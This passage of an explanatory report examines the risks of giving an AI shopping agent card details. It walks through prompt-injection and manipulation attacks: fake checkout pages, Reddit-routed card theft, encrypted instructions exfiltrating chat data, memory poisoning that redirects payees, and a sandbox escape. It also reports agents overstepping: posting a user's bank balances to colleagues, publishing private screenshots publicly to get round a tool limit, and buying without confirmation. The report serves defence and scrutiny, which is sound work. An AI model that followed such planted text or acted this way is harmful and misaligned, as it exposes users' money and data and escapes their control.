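Auto Review, which checks actions against the user's request, could catch this at step 4, but it would have to detect that the site doesn't belong to the airline. The traveller asked for a flight, and entering a card number at checkout is a normal part of buying one, so the web address may be the only clue.

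### What Link and a single-use card would change

Connecting Link wouldn't have prevented the theft. The agent already has her card number from the photo, so it can fill in the false checkout without sending Link a request for her to approve. If the agent then pays the real airline through Link, she will approve that legitimate $212 charge a minute after the theft.

If she had connected Link instead of sending the photo, the agent would have had to ask for a single-use card at step 4. She might have spotted an odd seller name in the request, or she might have approved it without much thought because she was expecting a request for about that amount.

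| What the agent can use | What the attacker gets | Most the attacker can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Card photo | The real card details | Whatever the bank lets through before it blocks the card |
| Card photo and Link | The real card details | The same |
| Link only, and she denies the request | Her name and address | Nothing |
| Link only, and she approves it | Her name and address, and a single-use card | $189, once |

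A single-use card caps the loss if an agent is tricked, but it doesn't make the agent harder to trick. It also makes the crime less attractive, because a thief who set up a fake airline would collect only one $189 payment from each victim.

### The experiments of 2025

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, ran a test very close to the flight example. They attacked two commercial products, Anthropic's Computer Use and a web agent called MultiOn. MultiOn went offline before they could record its success rates, so the reported rates cover only Computer Use. They put a card number and an address in Computer Use's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request.

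The researchers invented an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator" and built a website for it with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for card details. They then wrote Reddit posts that sent agents to the site. They chose an obscure product so that real shoppers wouldn't find the site, and they didn't save what the agent entered. The attacker could post on Reddit and run a website, but didn't know how the agent worked internally and couldn't observe it.

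The agent gave away the card details in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, and in none of 10 when the researchers gave it a direct link to the same site. Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust well-known platforms too much. That may be right, but the Reddit post also contained an instruction to go to the site and finish the task there, so some of the effect could come from that instruction rather than Reddit's reputation.

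Ten trials are enough to show that this agent was highly vulnerable, since ten successes out of ten rule out a true success rate below 74% at 95% confidence. The rate applies only to agents that have already landed on the malicious post. Li and colleagues chose not to measure how often an ordinary shopper's agent would land on one, because that would have meant planting malicious posts on busy pages.

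Plain text that sent the agent to the site with hardly any justification worked better than elaborate posts with pictures and a dedicated forum. The same agent also downloaded and ran a suspicious file in 10 out of 10 trials, and in 10 other trials it emailed the user's parents every time to ask for money or card details. The researchers also found that MultiOn could keep a card number in its long-term memory after the shopping was over, where the user couldn't see it.

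Guardio's *Scamlexity*, also from 2025, reports tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Guardio used an AI site builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet to simulate arriving from a misleading advertisement, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the address and card saved in the browser, and paid without asking. In others, it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or left the checkout to the human.

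Guardio sells protection against scams, and it doesn't report how many runs it did or how many went wrong, so its test shows that Comet could fall for a crude fake shop, but not how often. The shop contained no hidden instructions, so this was an ordinary scam, not prompt injection. In a separate test, Guardio hid instructions behind a fake "prove you're human" box, and Comet clicked a button that downloaded a file. The Walmart result is a useful warning about Vault because Comet could also fill in a stored card by itself, and keeping a card out of the chat doesn't help if the agent enters it at the wrong shop.

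Anthropic published test results for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, when it began a pilot in August 2025. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the agent worked without human approval, and 11.2% of the time after Anthropic added its defences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". The test also covered harms unrelated to card numbers, such as deleted files.

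The pilot also included defences outside the model. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, users could limit the agent to certain sites and had to confirm purchases, and Anthropic blocked financial sites. In a set of attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

### How much harder the attacks became in 2026

Those figures are now out of date. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that no attack in the company's original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. The new results count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never opens the page containing the attack.

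| Model | Additional safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes, as of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The probes scan web content for signs of an attack and warn the model. The action classifier blocks any action by the agent that doesn't match what the user asked for.

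Better model training alone cut the success rate by more than three-quarters between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The 2025 probes did very little against the 2026 attacks, which suggests that this kind of defence becomes less effective unless the company keeps updating it. The newer probes and the classifier together stopped nearly every attack. Anthropic was testing its own defences, and it doesn't give the number of attempts, so the true rate could be slightly above the reported zero. It checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all as low severity.

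Outside testers have had more success. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in an email led the agent to help take over the user's accounts on several platforms. One working attack is consistent with a low average success rate, but a low average doesn't lessen the harm to a user whose account is stolen.

#### Attacks that contain no instructions

A shop can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) and an earlier paper studied this with AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to prove what a buyer authorised. In the later paper, the attacker is a merchant who controls only the product listing and descriptions. Some descriptions contained instructions to fetch another customer's payment method, or to change the cart or the payee. A model trained to distrust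 instructions in a web page can reject those.

Other descriptions made the more expensive product sound better, and these worked even on models that had resisted the instructions. A travel site could do the same by describing its $310 fare as the only one with a guaranteed seat. If the agent believes this, the user receives a request for a real ticket at a real price and approves it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the earlier study of AP2, explains that the signature doesn't help because the manipulation happens before the signing, so the protocol certifies a bad decision. The user overpays for the ticket, but this kind of attack doesn't expose the card number.

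#### Attacks that wait in memory

An attacker can also get an agent to save something harmful in its memory that takes effect in a later session. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested this with 10 trials per attack on four models. Attempts to steal login details failed every time against the stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus, and worked more often on the weaker GPT-5.2 and Haiku. An attempt to make the agent promote a brand, however, succeeded in all 10 trials with GPT-5.5, four with GPT-5.2, one with Haiku and none with Opus.

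A more capable model isn't automatically safer, and a model that protects passwords well may still be vulnerable in other ways. The results showing zero successes are also uncertain, since no successes in 10 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) includes an example involving a payment. An agent running on the Qwen3 model read a product page for a monitor that ended with a fake exchange between a buyer and the shop. This led the agent to save a note about where to send future payments, and a later order named the attacker as the payee. The agent completed the user's task as normal. Nobody seems to have tried this on Grok Bot, but the attack relies on the agent's memory writes going unchecked, and xAI acknowledges that Auto Review doesn't check them.

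### What researchers found in Grok and Grok Bot

*Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, showed that prompt injection through a document could steer the chatbot's answers and that X's iPhone app could leak user data by loading images from outside servers. xAI closed all of his reports as "Informational". Willison, in a post of the same title, complained that the company didn't seem to be taking the problem seriously.

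#### The web chat

In the summer of 2026, Adversa AI attacked the Grok web chat, a separate product from Grok Bot. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page, which contained encrypted text that safety filters couldn't read. Grok decrypted the text with its own code tool, treated the result as trusted because it came from that tool, and followed the instructions inside. Without showing a warning, it then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to an address the attacker controlled.

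Cyber Security News reports a success rate of roughly 40% in about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. Decryption mistakes, not any defence, caused the failures, and these mistakes will become rarer as models get better at running code. Adversa AI told xAI about the problem on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. There were no reports of criminals using the attack.

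A card number typed into that chat would have leaked with the other prompts. It is less certain that a card photo would have leaked, because the demonstration used text about the user's health and no images. The model could presumably have copied the number from the photo if instructed to.

#### Grok Bot itself

The most serious finding about Grok Bot comes from Profero, an Israeli security company. According to ynet's *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (2026), Profero's Omri Segev Moyal found that a single malicious instruction to the agent was enough to break out of its isolated workspace and gain full control of the server. An attacker could then copy the browser's cookies, which were stored in a plain text file, and take over connected services such as email and calendars. The attacker could also leave a backdoor that kept working after the provider changed its access keys. Walla's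 *סכנה* (2026) reports that Profero found eight weaknesses.

Profero reported the problem on 24 August. According to ynet, it stayed open for more than 75 days and through more than 240 product updates. Musk gave his advice about card photos in the middle of that period.

ynet doesn't mention card theft or give a number of trials, so the finding isn't a success rate for stealing card photos. But an attacker with full control of the computer could probably watch the agent type a card number at checkout, whether the number came from a photo or from Vault. The attacker could also read any copy of the photo that the agent had saved as a file. The picture in the chat might be safer, since SpaceXSI keeps conversations elsewhere. Stolen cookies are a danger of their own, because they can let a thief into an airline or shop account that already has a card saved.

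Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at another security company, NewCore, found that Grok Bot wakes up by itself and uses connected apps. This could affect how often it encounters a planted instruction. The check-ins leave no trace in the chat and continue even if the user tells the agent to stop, but the agent asks before it changes anything in an app. The check-ins are on by default, though a setting that lets team administrators turn them off appeared eight days after NewCore complained.

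This is a design choice, not an attack, but it means a malicious email could reach the agent while its user is asleep and hasn't asked for anything. A leak can also happen without an attacker, as *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports.

### Why a low success rate may not be low enough

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of Anthropic's rates.

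| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (the 2025 pilot with defences) | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3.8% (Opus 5 without safeguards) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5 with safeguards) | 3% | 26% | 95% |

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts if the success rate is 3.8% per attempt, and in 231 attempts if it is 0.3%. Someone who can publish pages or send emails automatically can easily make that many attempts.

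Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but with these attacks it usually does. A 0.3% success rate could mean that every attack text works three times in a thousand, or that three texts in a thousand work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, the table greatly overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps repeating a text that fails, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it on everybody. Guardio makes a similar point about scams, where a criminal once had to fool people one by one and now has to break only one model.

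Real attackers also revise their text after failed attempts, so later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. Anthropic tries to account for this in some of its tests by using an automated attacker that applies and combines many known techniques.

The expected number of victims doesn't depend on whether the attacks succeed independently of one another. Suppose 10,000 people have a card photo in a chat and each of their agents reads one hostile page in a year. We should expect 380 stolen cards if 3.8% of attacks succeed, and 30 if 0.3% do. These inputs are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. For a careful user who books two flights a year on well-known sites, the risk at either rate could be tiny.

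### Which defences help

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) argues that language models can't fix the root cause of prompt injection, so developers must build guardrails around them. Anthropic's results show that training and guardrails together can make attacks much less likely to succeed. These findings are compatible because a model may become very good at judging which text to obey without ever having a foolproof way to tell.

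Filters that scan web content can't detect an attack they can't read, a limit that the encrypted attack on Grok exploited. Li and colleagues use their card experiment to explain a different problem with filters that check only the model's output. Entering a card number is fine in a real shop's form but not in a scammer's, and a filter that sees only the number can't tell the two cases apart.

Checking each action against the user's request avoids some of these problems and has the best published results. The check is harder when the harmful action resembles the requested one, as in the fake airline checkout. Anthropic's overall rates don't show how well its classifier handles such cases.

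Li and colleagues recommend that agents visit only sites on an approved list, check where links lead, and ask the user before opening a new domain. These precautions would probably have stopped the Denver attack at step 3, when the agent left the forum for an address that no airline owns. Li and colleagues didn't measure how well they work. Musk promised that Grok Bot would look for the best price, but an agent that can visit only ten approved shops will sometimes miss it.

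Adversa AI suggests splitting the work between two parts of the system. One part reads untrusted pages but has no tools or secrets, and passes on only structured facts, such as a flight number and a price. The other holds the credentials and never receives the pages. Before any data leaves the system, the user sees exactly what it contains and where it is going. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, reports that its product stopped the Grok attack when the company recreated it in a coding agent, but doesn't report a success rate over many trials.

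Asking the user to confirm a purchase helps prevent unwanted purchases, but it doesn't prevent disclosure of the card number unless the request shows the real web address and appears before the agent types the number. A prompt at the final "pay" button comes too late, because some pages can read a form while the agent is still filling it in.

The remaining defence is to give the agent a single-use card or a payment token instead of the real card number. The agent then can't disclose that number, even if it fails to spot a trick or an attacker tries many times.

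### Applying the laboratory rates to Grok Bot

None of the percentages above can be used as the success rate of attacks on Grok Bot. Grok Bot picks a model for each task, and *Bad Memory* found that the same attack could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

Even when Grok Bot uses a Claude model, Anthropic's near-zero results may not carry over. They come from Claude in Chrome, which has its own probes and classifier, whereas SpaceXSI runs its own agent with its own checks. The 3.8% rate for Opus 5 without safeguards is perhaps a fairer starting point. The true rate could easily be lower, because Grok Bot may now use the newer Opus 5.5 and Auto Review should stop some attacks. It could also be a good deal higher if Grok Bot uses one of the weaker models.

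How the agent receives the card might also matter. Li and colleagues supplied the card details as text, and Guardio used a card saved in the browser. A model might be more careful with a photo because it looks private, or less careful because the user has clearly just asked it to pay with that card.

The experiments establish that the attack needs little skill. They also give good reason to expect large differences between products, so SpaceXSI can't cite a competitor's numbers to reassure its users.

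A direct test would be fairly cheap. Testers could send Grok Bot photos of decoy cards, ask it to book flights, and lead it to a fake checkout page, repeating this with different models and attack texts. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) already measures how well spending agents detect fraud, although its public release leaves out the part that adapts attacks to the target. As with booking mistakes, about 300 runs without a stolen card number would rule out a theft rate above 1% for the attacks tested. One stolen number in the first ten runs would be a good reason to stop telling people to photograph their cards.

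## Leaks reported from Grok products in use

Nobody has published a decoy-card test of Grok Bot, so the public knows only about leaks that somebody happened to notice. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a card number leaking through the agent. Musk's "never happened yet" has therefore held up, provided he meant only cards. He published the last four digits of his own card, as Marquis points out in *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (2026), but the agent was not involved.

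Grok products have exposed many other things. Grok Build is the name of both a coding tool that runs in a terminal and an app builder inside the Grok chat, and neither is Grok Bot.

| Reported | Product | What got out | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok chat app | Conversations that users had shared | Anyone with a search engine |
| July 2026 | Grok Build, the coding tool | Whole folders from users' computers | SpaceXAI |
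| October 2026 | Grok Bot | One man's bank balances and spending | His colleagues |
| November 2026 | Grok Build, the app builder | Company records, patient data and passwords | Anyone who found the address |

### Shane Mac's bank balances

On 6 October 2026 Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, wrote on X that on 1 October an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) identifies the agent as Grok Bot from Mac's screenshots. The message, a "monthly financial audit", itemised the home gym he was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains, and listed his card repayments.

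Mac also posted his argument with the agent. When he told it that it had put his checking account in the company's "exec channel", the agent accepted the blame and promised to delete the message if it was still up, though people may already have read it.

Ancell attributes the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits another site, blames a mix-up of chat names. Both could be true, since a shared computer would explain how an agent doing office work could reach Mac's personal finances, and a mix-up of names would explain why it sent them to the wrong place. The agent's apology doesn't help decide between them, because language models readily produce admissions of fault when a user is angry. SpaceXSI doesn't seem to have explained the failure publicly.

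The evidence is Mac's own account, but he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed him. No attacker was involved. If Auto Review was on, it did not block the message.

A card photo could leak the same way if the agent attached the picture or copied the number into a message, though it has less reason to do that than to include balances in a financial audit. For example, a user might ask it to send colleagues the details of a group booking, and the agent could carelessly include the card it paid with. Everyone in the channel, and any app with permission to read it, would then have a working card number.

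Mac's case had been public for nine days when Musk wrote "never happened yet". It doesn't contradict his claim about cards, but it would contradict any broader claim that Grok Bot had never leaked a user's financial information.

Musk may also have meant that the agent had never mishandled a purchase. InternetUA reports that an agent ordered a swimsuit for Annika Benning, who only wanted help choosing a replacement for one she had returned. The agent paid with her refund and skipped the usual confirmation. The article doesn't name the agent, so her case isn't evidence against Grok Bot.

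### What the Finance integration adds

Mac's agent presumably got the balances through the Finance integration, which was less than a week old. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) covers the announcement, which Musk promoted on 26 September. Users can link bank, card and investment accounts and ask the agent to help manage their spending and investments.

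The connection runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to people's bank accounts. On 30 September, the day before Mac's leak, Musk shared a product video that also introduced bots a whole team can share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). In the same week, SpaceXAI was giving the agent access to personal bank data and making the agent easier to share with colleagues. There is no evidence that Mac used a shared bot, but the combination would make accidents like his more likely.

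When a user links a card through Plaid, the app normally receives balances, transactions and the last few digits of the account number, but not the full card number. A thief could use that data to embarrass the user or help a scammer pose as their bank, but couldn't buy a plane ticket with it. A thief with a photo of the card can spend money but can't see the balance. If a user has both linked a card and sent a photo, the agent has more data to leak, and a thief who got all of it would know which cards were worth trying first.

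The announcement is vague about what "manage" means. It could include moving money, though the examples are about searching accounts and getting advice.

### The coding tool that uploaded whole folders

In July 2026, a security researcher found that the Grok Build coding tool was sending users' entire code repositories to a Google Cloud storage area that SpaceXAI controlled. A repository holds a software project's files, which often include passwords and keys for other services. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*.

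The uploads stopped soon after the researcher published the findings. Users hadn't installed an update, so SpaceXAI had probably changed something on its own servers. The company replied that it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. This assurance didn't cover other customers, but Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

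No attacker was involved here either. SpaceXAI had built a tool that collected far more than it needed, and Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, wrote two days after Musk's promise that he hadn't seen an official explanation. SpaceXAI had by then disabled the feature and published the tool's code, so that outsiders could check what the program sends. They still can't check what happened to the copies on the company's side. Axios lists several other things that remained unclear, including how many users the uploads affected, how long SpaceXAI had stored the data and whether anybody had looked at it. (The Axios headline says that SpaceXAI "wipes" the data, but the article supports only a promise to do so.)

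Willison quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory, the folder that holds nearly everything a person keeps on a computer, and reported that it had uploaded their documents, photos and password manager database. If the user's phone copied its pictures to that computer, the upload could easily have included an old card photo they never meant to show to an AI system.

For somebody who has sent a card photo to Grok Bot, the upload itself matters less than what follows, because SpaceXAI receives that photo anyway. Axios notes that developers might need to replace their exposed passwords and keys, since deleting the files doesn't undo the exposure. An exposed card number might likewise need replacing, even if the photo is deleted.

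Companies can also change their promises not to keep data. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, despite zero-data-retention agreements with several business customers. There is no public information on whether Grok Bot sends card photos to either model.

### Shared chats and open apps

The closest precedent for a leaked card photo predates Grok Bot. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations from the Grok chat app. When users pressed a share button to get a link, perhaps to send to one friend, xAI put the conversation on a public web page that search engines could read. Some conversations included personal details, and at least one included a password. Forbes could also open images and documents that users had uploaded.

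Anyone who found the page for a shared chat could have seen any card photo in it, without any attack. The user had to press the share button first, but someone pleased that an AI agent had booked their flight might well do that.

A similar problem occurred in November 2026 with Grok's app builder, which makes a working app from a description typed into the chat. The security company Claroc tried 43,551 addresses of published apps and found 37,571 still online, of which 35,578 opened without a sign-in. Most were games, calculators and landing pages that their creators probably meant to be public. But about one in ten contained internal or personal information, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). One app had a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient, and another had employees' passwords in its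 code.

xAI had told users that they could open an app to themselves, to anyone with the link or to the whole internet. Claroc's findings suggest that there is little difference between the last two. Each app has its own web address, and when somebody opens it, their computer looks the address up in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Some companies record these lookups and let customers search them. An app whose creator sent the link to two colleagues could therefore turn up in a list that strangers can search.

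In the paid account that Claroc used, "Anyone with the link" was already selected when a creator published an app. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密* (2026), SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its own employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. This is a weak defence, because staff at SpaceXSI and X had built 24 of the open apps, including one that held a confidential onboarding plan for a new sales employee. Customers whose accounts start with "Anyone with the link" selected will probably publish confidential files too.

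Claroc also tested whether adding a sign-in would solve the problem. It built a customer list for an imaginary sales team of four, and Grok added buttons for signing in with Google or X. The code made everyone who signed in a team member before checking whether they belonged to the team, so the check always passed. An uninvited user could read, edit and delete the records.

SpaceXSI took down the 24 staff apps. By 12 November, Popular AI had found no confirmation that the company had changed the default or secured the other apps (*Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*, 2026). The team behind Meta's agent, Muse, faced a similar flaw in October and immediately disabled sharing.

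A card photo sent to Grok Bot would end up in one of these apps only if the user built the app and put it there, for example in a family trip planner with the booking details and the card used to pay for them. None of the coverage mentions card numbers among the exposed data.

### Why a leaked picture is harder to find

Coding agents from other companies have already published private images on their own. Researchers at the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from 343 companies in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Some of the images showed customers' billing records, according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026).

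*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how the screenshots became public. Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after screenshots of a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures to the private page where colleagues would review the change, so the agents put the screenshots in new public repositories and linked to them. The developers saw the pictures they had asked for and had no reason to look further.

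Grok Bot could meet the same kind of obstacle if, for instance, a hotel's website wouldn't accept an attachment, and it might then look for another place to put the file. There is no report of it doing this with a card photo. If it did, the tools that companies use to catch leaked passwords might not help, because they mostly read text. They can recognise a sixteen-digit card number in a message but miss the same number in a photo.

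None of the leaks above needed an attacker, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented them. Preventing them required safer defaults, less data collection and an agent that checks who will see a message before sending it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* does report an attack, in which somebody used a post in Morse code to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok.

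### Why these cases can't give a leak rate

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of chances for one, and neither number is public. Dividing Mac's one case by Grok Bot's 800,000 weekly users would not give a reliable estimate, because most of those users had probably never linked a bank account, especially in the first week of the Finance integration. Other people may also have had the same accident without reporting it publicly. Nobody outside the company knows how many people have sent card photos.

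Claroc found that 94.7% of the live apps it tried opened without a sign-in. This isn't the share of apps that leaked anything, because many creators wanted their apps to be public. The figure also covers only apps that Claroc could find, and the total number of Grok projects is unknown.

Public cases aren't a random sample either. Mac could see the leak in his own company's Slack, knew at once which agent had caused it, and had a following on X. A cardholder who finds a strange charge would struggle to trace it to Grok Bot, and might tell only the bank.

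### How much the silence is worth

If thieves use half of all leaked cards, one victim in 20 traces the theft to Grok Bot, and one in ten of those victims tells the public, each leaked card has a 0.25% chance of leading to a public report. The first three figures are invented, but they aren't outlandish.

| Cards leaked | Public reports to expect | Chance of no reports at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 98% |
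| 100 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

On these assumptions, the lack of reports is decent evidence against a leak of thousands of cards, but it hardly helps distinguish between no leaked cards and a hundred. A single large breach would also be easier to detect than the table suggests, because banks look for patterns among stolen cards and could notice that many victims used the same service.

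The period without reported leaks is also still short. Grok Bot was 65 days old when Musk made his claim, and by early December only eight weeks had passed since he first told people to photograph their cards. Claroc published its findings 83 days after the app builder became available on every plan, even though those apps were on the open internet the whole time. The theft of card numbers from a private chat could take much longer to discover, especially if the thief waits before using them.

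SpaceXSI could work with a bank to get much better evidence than a remark in brackets on X. The bank would issue 1,000 cards that nobody uses, testers would send photos of them to Grok Bot in ordinary chats without buying anything, and the bank would watch for attempted charges. Any attempt would point to a leak, since no shop would have received the numbers. If six months passed without one, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of card photos leak and get used within that time. The test wouldn't cover leaks during a purchase.

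## Who pays after a wrong booking or a stolen card

Musk has promised twice that users won't lose money if Grok Bot fails them, but the product's contracts make users pay for the agent's mistakes. Banks' own rules protect users far better against a stolen card number than against a ticket booked for the wrong day.

### The promises of August and October

Elon Musk's first promise, on 26 August, was about bank accounts. The owner of Teslaconomics, a popular X account about Tesla and SpaceX, was thinking of letting Grok Bot track his spending, move money and pay bills, though his partner strongly opposed it. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User Willing to Give* (2026) quotes Musk's reply: "Try it out. If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole."

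His October promise was more specific. In a comment on the flight post, he said SpaceX would pay for a mistake with a purchase or a leaked card.

Making someone whole usually means putting them back where they would have been without the harm, which can cost more than a refund. A traveller who arrives a day late because of a wrong ticket may also lose a night at a hotel. Jornal 24 Horas describes the promise more narrowly, as the return of the amount lost, and says the refund would be immediate, though Musk didn't give a timescale.

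SpaceX had received questions about the promise but hadn't confirmed it when RedUSERS covered it on 15 October. No public report describes anyone making a claim under either promise. SpaceX may have paid a few people privately, but users can't count on that.

### What Musk left open

A claimant would first have to prove that the agent was at fault. If she asked for Friday and the agent booked Saturday, the chat is good evidence. The chat is weaker evidence if she wrote "next Friday" on a Wednesday, or if she approved the charge without checking the date. A leak of her card details is much harder to prove, because SpaceXAI holds the records.

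Musk also didn't say whether a successful prompt injection counts as the agent's mistake or a crime by someone else. He set no maximum or deadline for claims, which leaves SpaceX free to decide later that a claim is too large or too old. It isn't clear whether users must go to their bank first. There is no claims form, only a general support address.

### Which contract applies

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* are the most specific rules, but they only supplement a customer's main agreement, which they don't identify. For many users, that agreement is probably Cursor's own, since Grok Bot runs on Cursor accounts.

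The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, could also apply. It covers Grok and the company's "other services for individuals", and SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026) extend it to bots that other users have built. The consumer contract doesn't cover Grok on X, where X's own terms apply, so those terms may also apply to somebody who reaches the agent by tagging it in a post. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes a company with a business contract liable for what its staff do with the service.

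Fortunately for anyone trying to work this out, the two documents most likely to matter agree on the main point.

| | Musk's October promise | Consumer terms | Grok Bot Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the wrong thing | SpaceX pays | The user pays | The user pays, with an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Card details leak | SpaceX pays | The user mostly pays, with the same exception | Duties to protect personal data under the main agreement still apply |
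| Maximum | None stated | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater, with the same exception | None of their own |
| Indirect losses | Probably included | Excluded | Excluded for the agent's actions, with the same exception |

Unlike Musk's promise, SpaceXAI's position isn't unusual. RedUSERS notes that Meta and OpenAI also hold users responsible for what agents do on their behalf.

#### How the terms treat a card photo

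The Grok Bot Terms make the customer responsible for the agent's actions even when the customer didn't intend or authorise them. Cursor describes approval controls as "aids only", so a user can't hold the company responsible if Auto Review misses a bad purchase.

The terms also require customers to follow the product's documentation, which now tells users to keep payment details out of the chat. Another clause holds customers responsible if they fail to use available safeguards. The company could therefore cite both clauses as reasons not to pay a customer who took Musk's advice and sent a card photo when Vault or Link was available.

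The customer must comply with other companies' rules as well, and some shops don't accept agents. 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) describes a mid-October warning in which Amazon told a Grok Bot user that the agent was unauthorised and that its continued access broke the terms the user had accepted. Musk advised buying elsewhere. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) also reports Amazon's block, which limits where the agent can look for the best price.

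#### What the cap is worth

A Premium subscriber pays $30 a month, so after four months the consumer cap rises from $100 to $120. The cap would cover a $640 ticket only after 22 months of Premium fees, or four months of Ultra fees at $200 a month. The cap is the most the company could owe, and the company would argue that it owes nothing because the same contract says users bear the costs of the agent's actions.

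The exception for gross negligence matters more for leaks. Texas law governs the contract, and under it gross negligence roughly means ignoring an extreme risk that the company actually knew about. A user whose card was stolen through the flaw that Profero reported in August, which stayed open for more than 75 days, could reasonably argue that the company was grossly negligent.

#### Texas courts and class actions

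The consumer terms send disputes to courts in Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas. If a court refuses to enforce that clause, the dispute goes to arbitration before a retired federal judge, and each side normally pays its own costs. A few hours of the judge's time could easily cost more than the ticket. Texas has low-cost courts for small claims, but a traveller from Denver would still have to bring her case there.

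Users also give up the right to class actions, in which many people with small losses share one lawsuit. SpaceXSI's waiver also covers claims against SpaceX, X and Cursor. Under the terms, users have one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring a state claim.

### Did users agree to these terms?

Two recent decisions suggest that some users of the Grok chat app never agreed to its terms. In Skaggs v. X.ai, decided on 13 August 2026, a user alleged that Grok had disclosed his confidential information. xAI tried to move the case to Texas, but a federal court in California found that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen had formed a contract. The notice about the terms was below the sign-up buttons, in small grey and white text on black, under a line for people who already had an account. In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, the law professor Goldman calls the design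 clearly deficient and the fixes trivially easy.

Rose v. SpaceXAI followed on 22 October. Customers complained that the company had tricked them into subscriptions that renewed automatically. The company invoked its arbitration clause, but the court refused to enforce it because the sign-up page again let people create an account without showing that they knew about the terms. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts this with Chen v. X Corp., in which a New York court sent a user's lawsuit to Texas under X's own terms because he had clicked "Got It" on an update notice. The user had no lawyer, and Goldman doubts that the argument would do as well against a user who had one.

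The cap, the Texas clause and the class-action waiver do not apply to a Grok Bot user who never accepted the consumer terms. But Skaggs and Rose were about the chat app's screens. Cursor's sign-up process may be better, and SpaceXAI has had good reason to fix its own since August.

### Could Musk's post bind SpaceX?

The best-known precedent for the user's side is an 1892 English case in which the Court of Appeal made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a customer who had caught influenza. The company had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone who used its product as directed and still fell ill. The customer accepted the offer by using the product, without writing to the company. American courts recognise the same kind of contract.

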